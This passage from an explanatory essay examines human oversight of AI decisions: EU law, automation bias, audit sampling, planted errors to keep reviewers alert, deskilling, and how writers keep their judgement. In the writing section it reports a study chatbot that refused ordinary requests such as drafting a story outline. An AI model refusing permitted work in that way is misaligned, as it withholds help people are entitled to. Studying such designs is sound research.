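This test is sensible because it depends on what settles the outcome, not on who signs the letter. But its result depends heavily on the facts of each case. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it wasn't obvious that a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved. The court didn't say how often a bank would have to depart from the scores before they stopped counting as decisions.

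The rule may still change. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. An early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped that change, according to the digital-rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the governments have since agreed their position on the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until it agrees its own. Britain has already replaced its copy of Article 22 with rules that depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's data to evaluate or predict things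 about them.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the person doing the checking. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong
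- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

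The Act doesn't say how many mistakes an overseer should catch, and some of its requirements offer weak protection by themselves. In the European Commission's own experiment, for example, telling professionals about the AI's bias didn't make them warier of its advice.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). It adopted the change on June 29, 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). A hiring system can therefore operate in the EU for another year before Article 14 applies to it, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

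Some courts have gone further and kept AI out of the decision. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy that forbids judges in the state's district courts from using AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for some other tasks, such as translation, but a person has to check the results. This rule is easier to state than a requirement for "meaningful" review, though it is hard to tell from a finished judgment whether the judge obeyed it.

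### Who takes the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people couldn't reliably do what these policies required.

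Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad system. If an agency doesn't trust an algorithm to decide alone, it ought to improve the algorithm or stop using it, but the policy lets it point to its staff as the safeguard instead. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and has said that the algorithm causes few if any unintended harms because workers use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

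Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld the sentence because Loomis would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it raises all the court's worries about errors and bias. A court could reasonably answer that scores should only tip close cases, but it would then need evidence of how accurate they are in those cases, which a judge's discretion can't provide.

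Oversight also affects who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system and the people behind it by putting the blame on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious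 mistake, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to put one person in the car instead of two, and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. Somebody who watches a car drive itself for hours is likely to stop paying attention, and Uber was much better placed than the driver to plan for that.

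Green gives a similar case from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", but he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective was not the one who decided to keep using it.

### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. He assumes that it doesn't work until the agency provides evidence, but he doesn't want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone.

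The agency would first ask whether the decision should involve an algorithm. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can do most or all of the work if the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

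Those tests have to include the people as well as the software. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then testing the officials who would do the job. The agency would publish the results and its plan for monitoring the system, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires something like this for surveillance technology. City departments there can't use it until the city council has discussed it in public and voted.

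*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. This would be a good standard for human review, because an agency couldn't meet it by showing that an official had signed every form.

One objection is that the proposal may protect a bad status quo. New York's bail judges never had to show they were good at predicting who would come back to court, and they weren't very good at it. If a new system has to pass a long review while the existing one faces none, people may keep suffering from avoidable mistakes. An agency could deal with this by also testing its officials without the algorithm, which it needs to do anyway to tell whether the algorithm helps. Another difficulty is that suppliers update their software often, so last year's test may not be a good guide to this year's version.

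Green's evidence is also several years old, and the radiologists at Northwell Health show that good oversight is possible. Both points weaken the case for his general pessimism, but testing oversight is more worthwhile because it evidently works in some places and not in others.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An official who has just read the software's recommendation may find it hard to judge the case independently. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of breast scans rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

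The obvious remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, and experiments have found that it can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on an AI. People who had to think first accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw its answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

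People who decide before seeing the machine's advice can still be influenced by it. The West Point cadets had already identified each aircraft when the advice arrived, and they sometimes switched to a wrong answer. But deciding first leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand, so an employer can see who changes their mind and whether they were right to.

The software saves little or no time if a reviewer decides every case independently. That may be acceptable for a parole board or a cancer diagnosis. An office that bought the software to get through more cases could ask reviewers for independent answers on only a sample.

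### Time and authority to disagree

No amount of training would let a Nevada referee properly check a ruling on an unemployment appeal in five minutes. An institution can find this kind of problem before it buys an AI system by timing how long a careful person needs to check a typical case.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly, or checking students close to a grade boundary. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, but people who find a job pointless are unlikely to do it carefully for years.

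A reviewer's authority depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. Some agencies let officials agree with an algorithm in one click but require written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override it. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, making disagreement more work reduced both good and bad corrections. To discourage careless overrides without encouraging careless agreement, an agency could ask officials to give reasons whether they agree or override, at least in some cases.

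Guidance from European and British data-protection authorities warns that if reviewers nearly always accept an AI's output, the decision may count as solely automated. This makes sense when the software is poor, but if it is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 99% of cases, and so will somebody who approves almost everything without looking. Staff who have to meet a target for disagreement will overturn correct decisions. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, somebody has to check which decisions were right.

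### Checking a sample

Suppose an office uses software to decide 2,000 applications a day, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. If the office can afford only ten reviewers, they'll have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

It could instead have people review 100 randomly chosen cases a day, which takes about two reviewers. If the software gets 1% of cases wrong, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over a five-day week the reviewers see 500 cases, and the chance rises to more than 99%. After 20 working days they'll have seen about 20 errors, enough to put the true error rate at very roughly 0.6% to 1.4%, if they recognise the errors.

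A random audit can therefore show whether the software is getting worse, but it doesn't protect each applicant. The software makes about 20 mistakes a day, and on average the audit will include only one of them.

The office can do better by concentrating on rejections. Suppose it rejects 200 of the 2,000 applications, ten of them wrongly, and the other ten mistakes are among the 1,800 approvals.

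| What people review each day | Cases | Full-time reviewers | Errors among those cases, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 42 | 20 |
| A random sample of all cases | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| A random sample of rejections | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Every rejection | 200 | 4 | 10 |

With four reviewers, the office could have a person look at every rejection before it goes out. It would still need to check a small random sample of approvals, or it would never find out about mistakes in the applicants' favour.

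Wrong rejections also deserve more attention because they are easy to miss. If an employer hires an unsuitable person, the manager soon finds out, but nobody at the company learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. Applicants can complain, but most don't know why the software turned them down.

Audits can also reveal patterns, such as discrimination, that no reviewer could see in a single case. Gaube and colleagues call this monitoring systemic oversight, and distinguish it from correcting individual outputs as they appear. The people doing it need the power to have the software retrained or withdrawn, because correcting only the sampled cases leaves the fault in the software.

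### Planting errors and paying people to find them

When software is nearly always right, a reviewer can do well by agreeing with everything. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that better AI therefore makes it more expensive to motivate people to check it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might rationally respond by delaying a better system, accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable software that keeps its staff attentive.

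*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows how bad this can get. Suppose that catching a share *e* of the AI's errors takes a reviewer effort worth *e*² dollars per case. Catching every error then takes effort worth $1, but catching half takes only 25 cents' worth, because the first errors are the easiest to find. The company pays the reviewer a reward *R* for each case that ends up right, and the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Net of effort, the reviewer earns an average of *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*² per case, and does best by choosing *e* = *pR*/2.

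To get reviewers to catch half the errors, the company therefore has to set *R* at 1/*p* dollars. That is $10 a case when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as errors become rarer, though a better-designed scheme may slow the growth. Spot checks don't help, because the AI will have been right in most of the cases checked.

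The proof assumes that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. Without that limit, a company could threaten reviewers with large fines for missed errors, but low-paid staff would then pay for the software's mistakes, which is close to what Elish describes.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small share of cases, where the company already knows the right answer, it replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one and pays a bonus to reviewers who catch it. Suppose it does this in 5% of cases and pays $20 for each planted error caught. A reviewer's reward for looking harder then no longer depends on how accurate the AI is, and it again pays to catch half the errors. The bonuses cost an average of 50 cents a case.

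Airport security already uses the same idea. Software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into some X-ray images of luggage, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. In an office, the planted errors have to look like the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The office can do this by reusing mistakes that people caught in the past. It also has to make sure that no planted error reaches an applicant.

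Planted errors also show roughly what share of the AI's mistakes each reviewer corrects, which is otherwise very hard to measure. The office should check a sample of overrides too, since a bonus for finding errors may tempt reviewers to report errors that aren't there.

This theory assumes that reviewers work only as hard as they are paid to. Northwell's radiologists caught hundreds of missed clots without a bonus for each one, and a bonus made no clear difference to the people checking emissions figures. But payment can help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which 180 people classified images with an AI's advice. A dynamic payment scheme made them rely less on bad advice and improved the results, while a static scheme encouraged them to game the payments.

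Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests making the AI's failures easier to predict. If reviewers know that the AI is reliable on typed forms but makes more mistakes on handwriting, they can concentrate on the handwriting, as the markers in the workshops wanted to do.

### Practising without the AI

A reviewer also has to remain good enough at the task to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that people may lose this ability comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

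Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients, and afterwards in 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. It didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as their workload or the kind of patient they examined without it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may still have been able to find adenomas but have grown used to waiting for the software to point them out. Lost skill and reliance on the software would both be a problem for a hospital that expects doctors to notice what the AI misses.

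In the model used by *The Institutional Window*, people gain skill when they work on cases that the AI gets wrong, and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*) of all cases, where *π* is the AI's error rate, *φ* is how fast they learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, they must work on half the cases when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* concludes that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat the purpose of buying it.

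That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that people learn only from the AI's failures. A doctor who reads a scan unaided and then finds out the answer surely learns something even if the AI would have been right. If such a case teaches half as much as one the AI gets wrong, more reliable AI would still require more practice, but only slightly more. In the same example, the share needed would rise from about 15% when the AI is wrong 10% of the time to 17% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

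Airlines have had this problem for decades. In 2009 an Air France jet flying from Brazil to Paris lost its speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. Elish uses the crash as another example of a moral crumple zone, because automation had left the pilots with little practice for taking over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

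The office with 2,000 applications a day could also use its audit to keep staff in practice. The two reviewers would decide the 100 sampled cases before seeing the software's decisions, then compare the two sets of answers. If 20 staff took turns, each would decide cases unaided one day in ten.

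## How can writers keep their own judgement when AI can write?

Unlike a decision on an application, which an office can check afterwards, an essay about whether a town should allow a data centre has no correct version to compare it with. The writer has to work out what to think, and many writers do that by writing.

Janet Emig, who studied how people compose, made an influential case that writing is a way of thinking in *Writing as a Mode of Learning* (1977). Ten years later the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing. In "knowledge telling", people put down what they already know, roughly as it comes to mind. In "knowledge transforming", they rethink their ideas when they have trouble with the text. For example, a writer may struggle to finish a sentence because the two claims it joins don't fit together, and have to give one of them up. The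 claim that writing is thinking is true mainly of knowledge transforming, and much less of routine writing such as an email to tell people that a meeting has moved.

A resident who wants to write 800 words for her local paper about a proposed data centre first has to choose a question. "Will it bring jobs?" leads to a different essay from "Who pays if the company leaves after ten years?" To select evidence, she has to decide whether to trust the company's estimate of its water use. When she puts her points in order, she may notice that the third doesn't follow from the second. To phrase a claim, she has to choose between "will raise bills" and the weaker "could raise bills". When she revises, she reads the essay as an opponent would, and may find that she no longer believes her conclusion.

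### The same essay written three ways

The table shows who makes each of these choices under three ways of dividing the work.

| Choice | AI drafts, she edits | She drafts, AI criticises | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The AI, unless her request settles it | She does | She does |
| Evidence | The AI, though she can cut and add | She does, and the AI may point out gaps | She does |
| Order | The AI, though she can rearrange | She does, and the AI may object | She does |
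| Phrasing | The AI, except where she rewrites | She does, unless she pastes in its sentences | She does |
| Revision | She does, but on reasoning that isn't hers | She does, accepting or rejecting each criticism | She does, perhaps with a friend's comments |

Suppose a writer asks an AI for an essay on whether her town should approve a data centre. The draft weighs jobs against water and noise and recommends proceeding with caution. She corrects the number of jobs, cuts a dull paragraph and makes the ending firmer. But the draft leaves out the 15-year tax exemption the company has asked for, and nothing on the page reminds her of it. Automation bias may make her slow to disagree with what the draft says, and it is even harder for her to notice an argument that is missing.

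Good prose can also hide bad reasoning. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (2026) is by a scientist with decades of experience who finds it about twice as hard to spot sloppy logic in trainees' drafts when AI has polished them. The trainees also lose the back-and-forth over an imperfect draft, which is how they used to learn. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people often accept AI text with few changes.

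The resident could keep more of the judgement and still have the AI draft if her request set out the question, her answer, her evidence and the order of her points. She would then have done much of the thinking before she typed the request, and the AI would mostly supply the phrasing.

In the second version, she reads the council's papers, decides that the important question is who pays if the company leaves, and writes a draft. She then asks the AI for the strongest objections and tells it not to rewrite anything. One objection is that she has ignored the tax revenue the school would get. She checks the budget, finds the objection partly right, and narrows her argument to the tax exemption. She rejects the AI's suggestion of a paragraph on noise because the nearest house is two miles away. If she had asked it to "improve" the draft, it might have changed "could raise bills" to "will raise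 bills", and she might not have noticed that she couldn't support the new claim.

This kind of criticism can help. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a large university course, where 11 teaching assistants commented on students' drafts with AI suggestions for one assignment and without them for another. Students revised better when their teaching assistant had the suggestions. The teaching assistants filtered the AI's comments, so the trial doesn't show what happens when students get them directly.

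Without AI, the resident makes every choice and may never think of the school budget, unless a friend or the paper's editor brings it up. She'll probably also take the longest.

Researchers have studied the first arrangement more than the second. In a 2026 review summarised by Stanford SCALE, Luis Pablo Prieto and colleagues found 46 papers in which AI creates or answers and people refine, and 18 in which people create and AI assesses. Students may divide the work differently. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students who had just drafted a proposal reported using AI in 59 of 129 responses. Of these 59, 39 reported using it to improve their writing, six to generate part of the essay and two to generate all of it, though students may under-report that last use.

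### Brain scans and surveys

The most famous evidence that AI weakens writers' thinking comes from MIT. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people as they wrote short essays on questions from a college admissions test. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Those writing unaided had the strongest connectivity between brain regions, and the ChatGPT users had the weakest. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

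After three sessions, 18 of the participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing alone. Brain connectivity rose in those who stopped using ChatGPT, but not to the level of those who had written alone from the start. The researchers suggested that relying on AI might build up a "cognitive debt". But connectivity also rose in those who started using ChatGPT after writing alone, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that AI makes the brain less active.

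Nataliya Kosmyna cautioned in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study can't show the long-term effects of habitual use. The people who switched were also rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, so their task wasn't quite the same as before.

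Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the design needed about 159 participants. That figure assumes a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a demanding standard, but 54 people is few by most standards and 18 is very few. The original researchers may also have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many. Their paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the last session.

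The result most relevant to judgement is that people had trouble quoting sentences they didn't compose, which is hardly surprising. Search-engine users quoted about as well as people writing alone, so using an outside tool didn't seem to be a problem in itself.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers, asked 319 people who use AI at work to describe 936 tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. So did those who trusted their own ability to evaluate the AI's output, according to Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*

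The survey can't show that trusting AI makes people think less, because they may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought. People also judge their own thinking poorly, as a later experiment found when it also measured their performance.

### When to bring in the AI

In that experiment, from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents about a local decision and asked them to write an essay arguing for one choice. Some of the documents were irrelevant or untrustworthy. The task is close to what the resident is doing. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes and was allowed to use an AI for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The table gives their average scores, which mainly reflect how many valid arguments they drew from the documents.

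| When the AI was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began alone. The overall reversal is statistically clear, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes aren't.

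People who got the AI late in the 30-minute task made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Some of them seem to have used the AI to add points from the other side. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. But participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that rely on such ratings.

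The scores don't measure whether anyone reached a wise decision. Still, for a writer who has time, they support the habit of reading the material and writing down an answer and the reasons for it before asking an AI what the other side would say. A reporter with ten minutes to file may do better to start with the AI.

A writer can also ask an AI for comments but never for text. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tried a stricter version with 22 creative writers, using a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, such as writing a story outline. It explained what the writer would miss by using AI and suggested alternatives, such as visiting a new café for inspiration. The writers' reactions varied with the stage of writing and their beliefs about how good writing comes about. The study didn't test whether anyone wrote better as a result.

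### AI that explains and AI that does the work

There is far more research on students than on professional writers, though much of it is weak. A November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others did not test for cause and effect, but some were experiments with weaknesses. Of the 868 papers the reviewers considered for this update, 201 were experiments or close to it, and 32 met the standard.

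The reviewers concluded that students are more likely to learn when AI helps them understand something than when it produces their work, although neither use helps consistently. In one study they cite, students on an online maths platform spent less time on text-based practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs after ChatGPT came out. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones. Most of the recent studies took place in universities, and the most common subjects were science and computing, so they are indirect evidence about essay writing.

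The experiment closest to essay writing is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and was still 3.9 points ahead a week later. The group also wrote better essays the second time, without AI.

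Students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, so this result is evidence against the view that writing is always the best way to learn. But the students were mostly learning how something works, which a good explanation can teach. That is a different kind of task from deciding whether a town should give a company a tax exemption.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used the AI. Those who mainly had it write for them submitted first essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they did no better than students who had never had it. Students who had used it mostly for explanations kept their lead in the test. Only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, were in the first group. They had chosen to work that way, so they may have cared less about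 the subject to begin with.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose which people to steer towards a particular way of using AI, for example by giving them a tutor that withholds answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them the steered students later scored higher.

They attribute this to incentives. A student who wants a good grade normally has to read, think and write to get one. More effort still produces a better essay if AI explains a concept, because the student has to use that concept in the essay. But if AI writes the essay, extra effort hardly changes the grade, so only students who want to learn for its own sake have much reason to work harder.

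### Should a writing course refuse AI?

Some university writing teachers would rather keep AI out of their courses. In November 2024, Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre (2024) announced *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, a guide that gives ten premises for treating refusal as a position of their discipline. The three favour refusing AI "when and where we are able to do so", according to a passage from the guide that Hult (2025) posted to a mailing list.

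Two of the three, Fernandes and McIntyre, explain their reasons in the podcast *Everyone’s Writing with AI (Except Me!)*. They object to AI's environmental damage, its dependence on exploited labour and other people's writing, and its tendency to erase varieties of English that differ from the standard one. These objections would remain even if AI made every student a better thinker. The guide also includes an argument about thinking, from the writing scholar Annette Vee. She accepts that language models will write well, but says that, unlike good teaching, they "will not produce challenging, thoughtful, innovative humans". The blogger who quotes this in *A Principled Stand Against #AI #EduSky* (2024) found the guide unconvincing as a whole but agreed with that line.

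Megan McIntyre runs the writing programme at the University of Arkansas, where teachers of first-year courses can choose between two policies. They can ask students not to use AI, or they can specify where it is allowed, require students to cite it, and spend class time on the ethical questions. Teachers may not require AI use, write feedback with AI, or run students' work through an AI detector. After a year, McIntyre reported no great increase in misconduct cases, though she was sure some students had used AI unnoticed. Without detectors, the number of cases is weak evidence of how many students did so.

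Maggie Fernandes adds that a course lasts only 15 or 16 weeks, so a teacher who spends some of them on prompting has to drop something else. She also thinks teachers help make AI inevitable when they all teach with it.

In *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*, published by Writing Commons, a group of writing professors replied to the three. They share many of the concerns but argue that resistance alone can't prepare students for jobs where AI is already common.

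*The Agency Paradox* (AI, Writing, and Work, 2026) objects to bans on more philosophical grounds. Rob Lively had urged colleges to consider allowing no AI for any writing task, so that students would make their own choices. The essay replies that the choice of tools is one of them. A student exercises judgement by weighing up AI and turning it down, but not by obeying a rule against it.

A ban on AI does remove the choice of tool, but a writer makes many other choices, and students who let AI draft leave most of them to it. A drawing class that forbids tracing also removes one choice, but its students then have to decide where every line goes. The objection is stronger against a ban covering a whole degree, because students could graduate without ever having practised deciding when to use AI. It hardly applies to the Arkansas programme, where some courses allow AI and none requires it. A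 college could reasonably have new students write unaided and give them more say over using AI later, once they can tell what an AI draft has left out.

### Rules that require a human author

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by applying to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his "Creativity Machine" listed as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the appeals court's decision in place but wasn't a ruling on the case, although Hiltzik, in *In two new court cases, judges find that AI does not have human intelligence*, infers that the Supreme Court agreed.

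That decision doesn't rule out copyright for people who use AI as a tool. Thaler lost because he insisted that the machine was the only author. The Copyright Office has said that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author, but that people can copyright what they add or arrange themselves.

If the resident had an AI write her essay from a one-line request, she could claim copyright in little beyond her own edits. She can claim all of the essay she drafted herself, even though the point about the school budget came from the AI, because copyright protects wording and not ideas. Copyright therefore doesn't reliably show who exercised judgement, since someone who rewrites an AI's whole argument in their own words can own the result.

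The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and mostly has to take their word for it. Thaler's case was easy because he disclosed the AI's role. Someone who lies may get a registration, and lose it only if the facts come out later, for example in a lawsuit. People can also still sell AI writing, but they have no right to stop others from copying it.

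Labels for human work also depend on honesty. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and sign a licence to use the mark. Readers can look up the book in a public database. The Guild can act against misuse only if somebody discovers it. If the mark becomes common, readers may grow suspicious of honest authors who never applied for it.

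Academic journals mostly allow AI as long as a person takes responsibility for the work. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals not to accept a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for accuracy. It also tells them to have authors disclose their use of AI. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then began allowing it with disclosure that November. Editors rely mainly on what authors tell them, and sometimes miss obvious signs of AI use. In 2024 an Elsevier journal published a paper whose introduction began with a chatbot's offer of "a possible introduction for your topic".

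Amazon's 2023 rules for self-published books come closer to distinguishing between the resident's first two versions. Authors must tell Amazon if AI created the text, even if they edited it heavily, but not if they wrote it themselves and used AI to refine it. Amazon doesn't tell readers, though, so the rule does little to help someone who wants a book written by a person.

Screenwriters have stronger protection because they bargained for it together. According to Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, the contract that the Writers Guild of America won in 2023 barred studios from replacing writers with AI or making them use it. A union can pursue a studio that breaks such a contract, but most writers don't have a union. For everyone else, Truthdig urges editors and teachers to learn to recognise AI prose and refuse it. It concedes that this gets harder as the models improve, though its prediction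 that they would soon stop improving was wrong.

Software can help identify AI text, but not who did the thinking. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a detector flagged 86% of the text from students who had AI do the work, and 21% of the text from students who had mainly used it for explanations. Some of that 21% may have come from AI and some may be false alarms, but an editor who sees only the score can't tell which.

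The local paper's editor could instead call the resident and ask why she focused on the tax exemption, or what would change her mind. If she made those choices herself, she can explain them. She could prepare answers with an AI, but she would have to understand the argument and decide whether she believed it to defend the essay against unexpected questions.

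## Will competition push people out of decisions anyway?

A resident who spends a week on an essay about a data centre loses little if somebody else publishes one in ten minutes, but companies and armies often lose when a rival acts faster. This is a problem for anyone who believes both that nobody can refuse AI and that people should keep the judgement. If rivals overtake those who go without AI, they should also overtake those who use AI but make it wait for a person to decide.

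Keeping a human in the loop is itself a partial refusal of AI, because the institution does not let AI make the final decision. If the institution can do this and stay competitive only when its rivals do the same, it needs the kind of coordination assumed to be impossible in step 2 of the argument.

The best defence of the argument is that a partial refusal is a much smaller disadvantage than a full one. An army that has a person approve every strike is slower than one that doesn't, but it may still be far stronger than an army without AI. Competition could then force societies to adopt AI and still leave time for a person to decide.

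How much time competition leaves for people to decide depends on how fast the rest of the work is. Suppose a company spends nine days improving its product and a manager then takes one day to decide whether the change is wise. A rival works equally fast but skips the manager's decision. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the work but not the decision.

| Speed of the work | Days with the manager | Days without | How much faster the rival is |
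|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 4 | 3 | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| 30 times | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 times |

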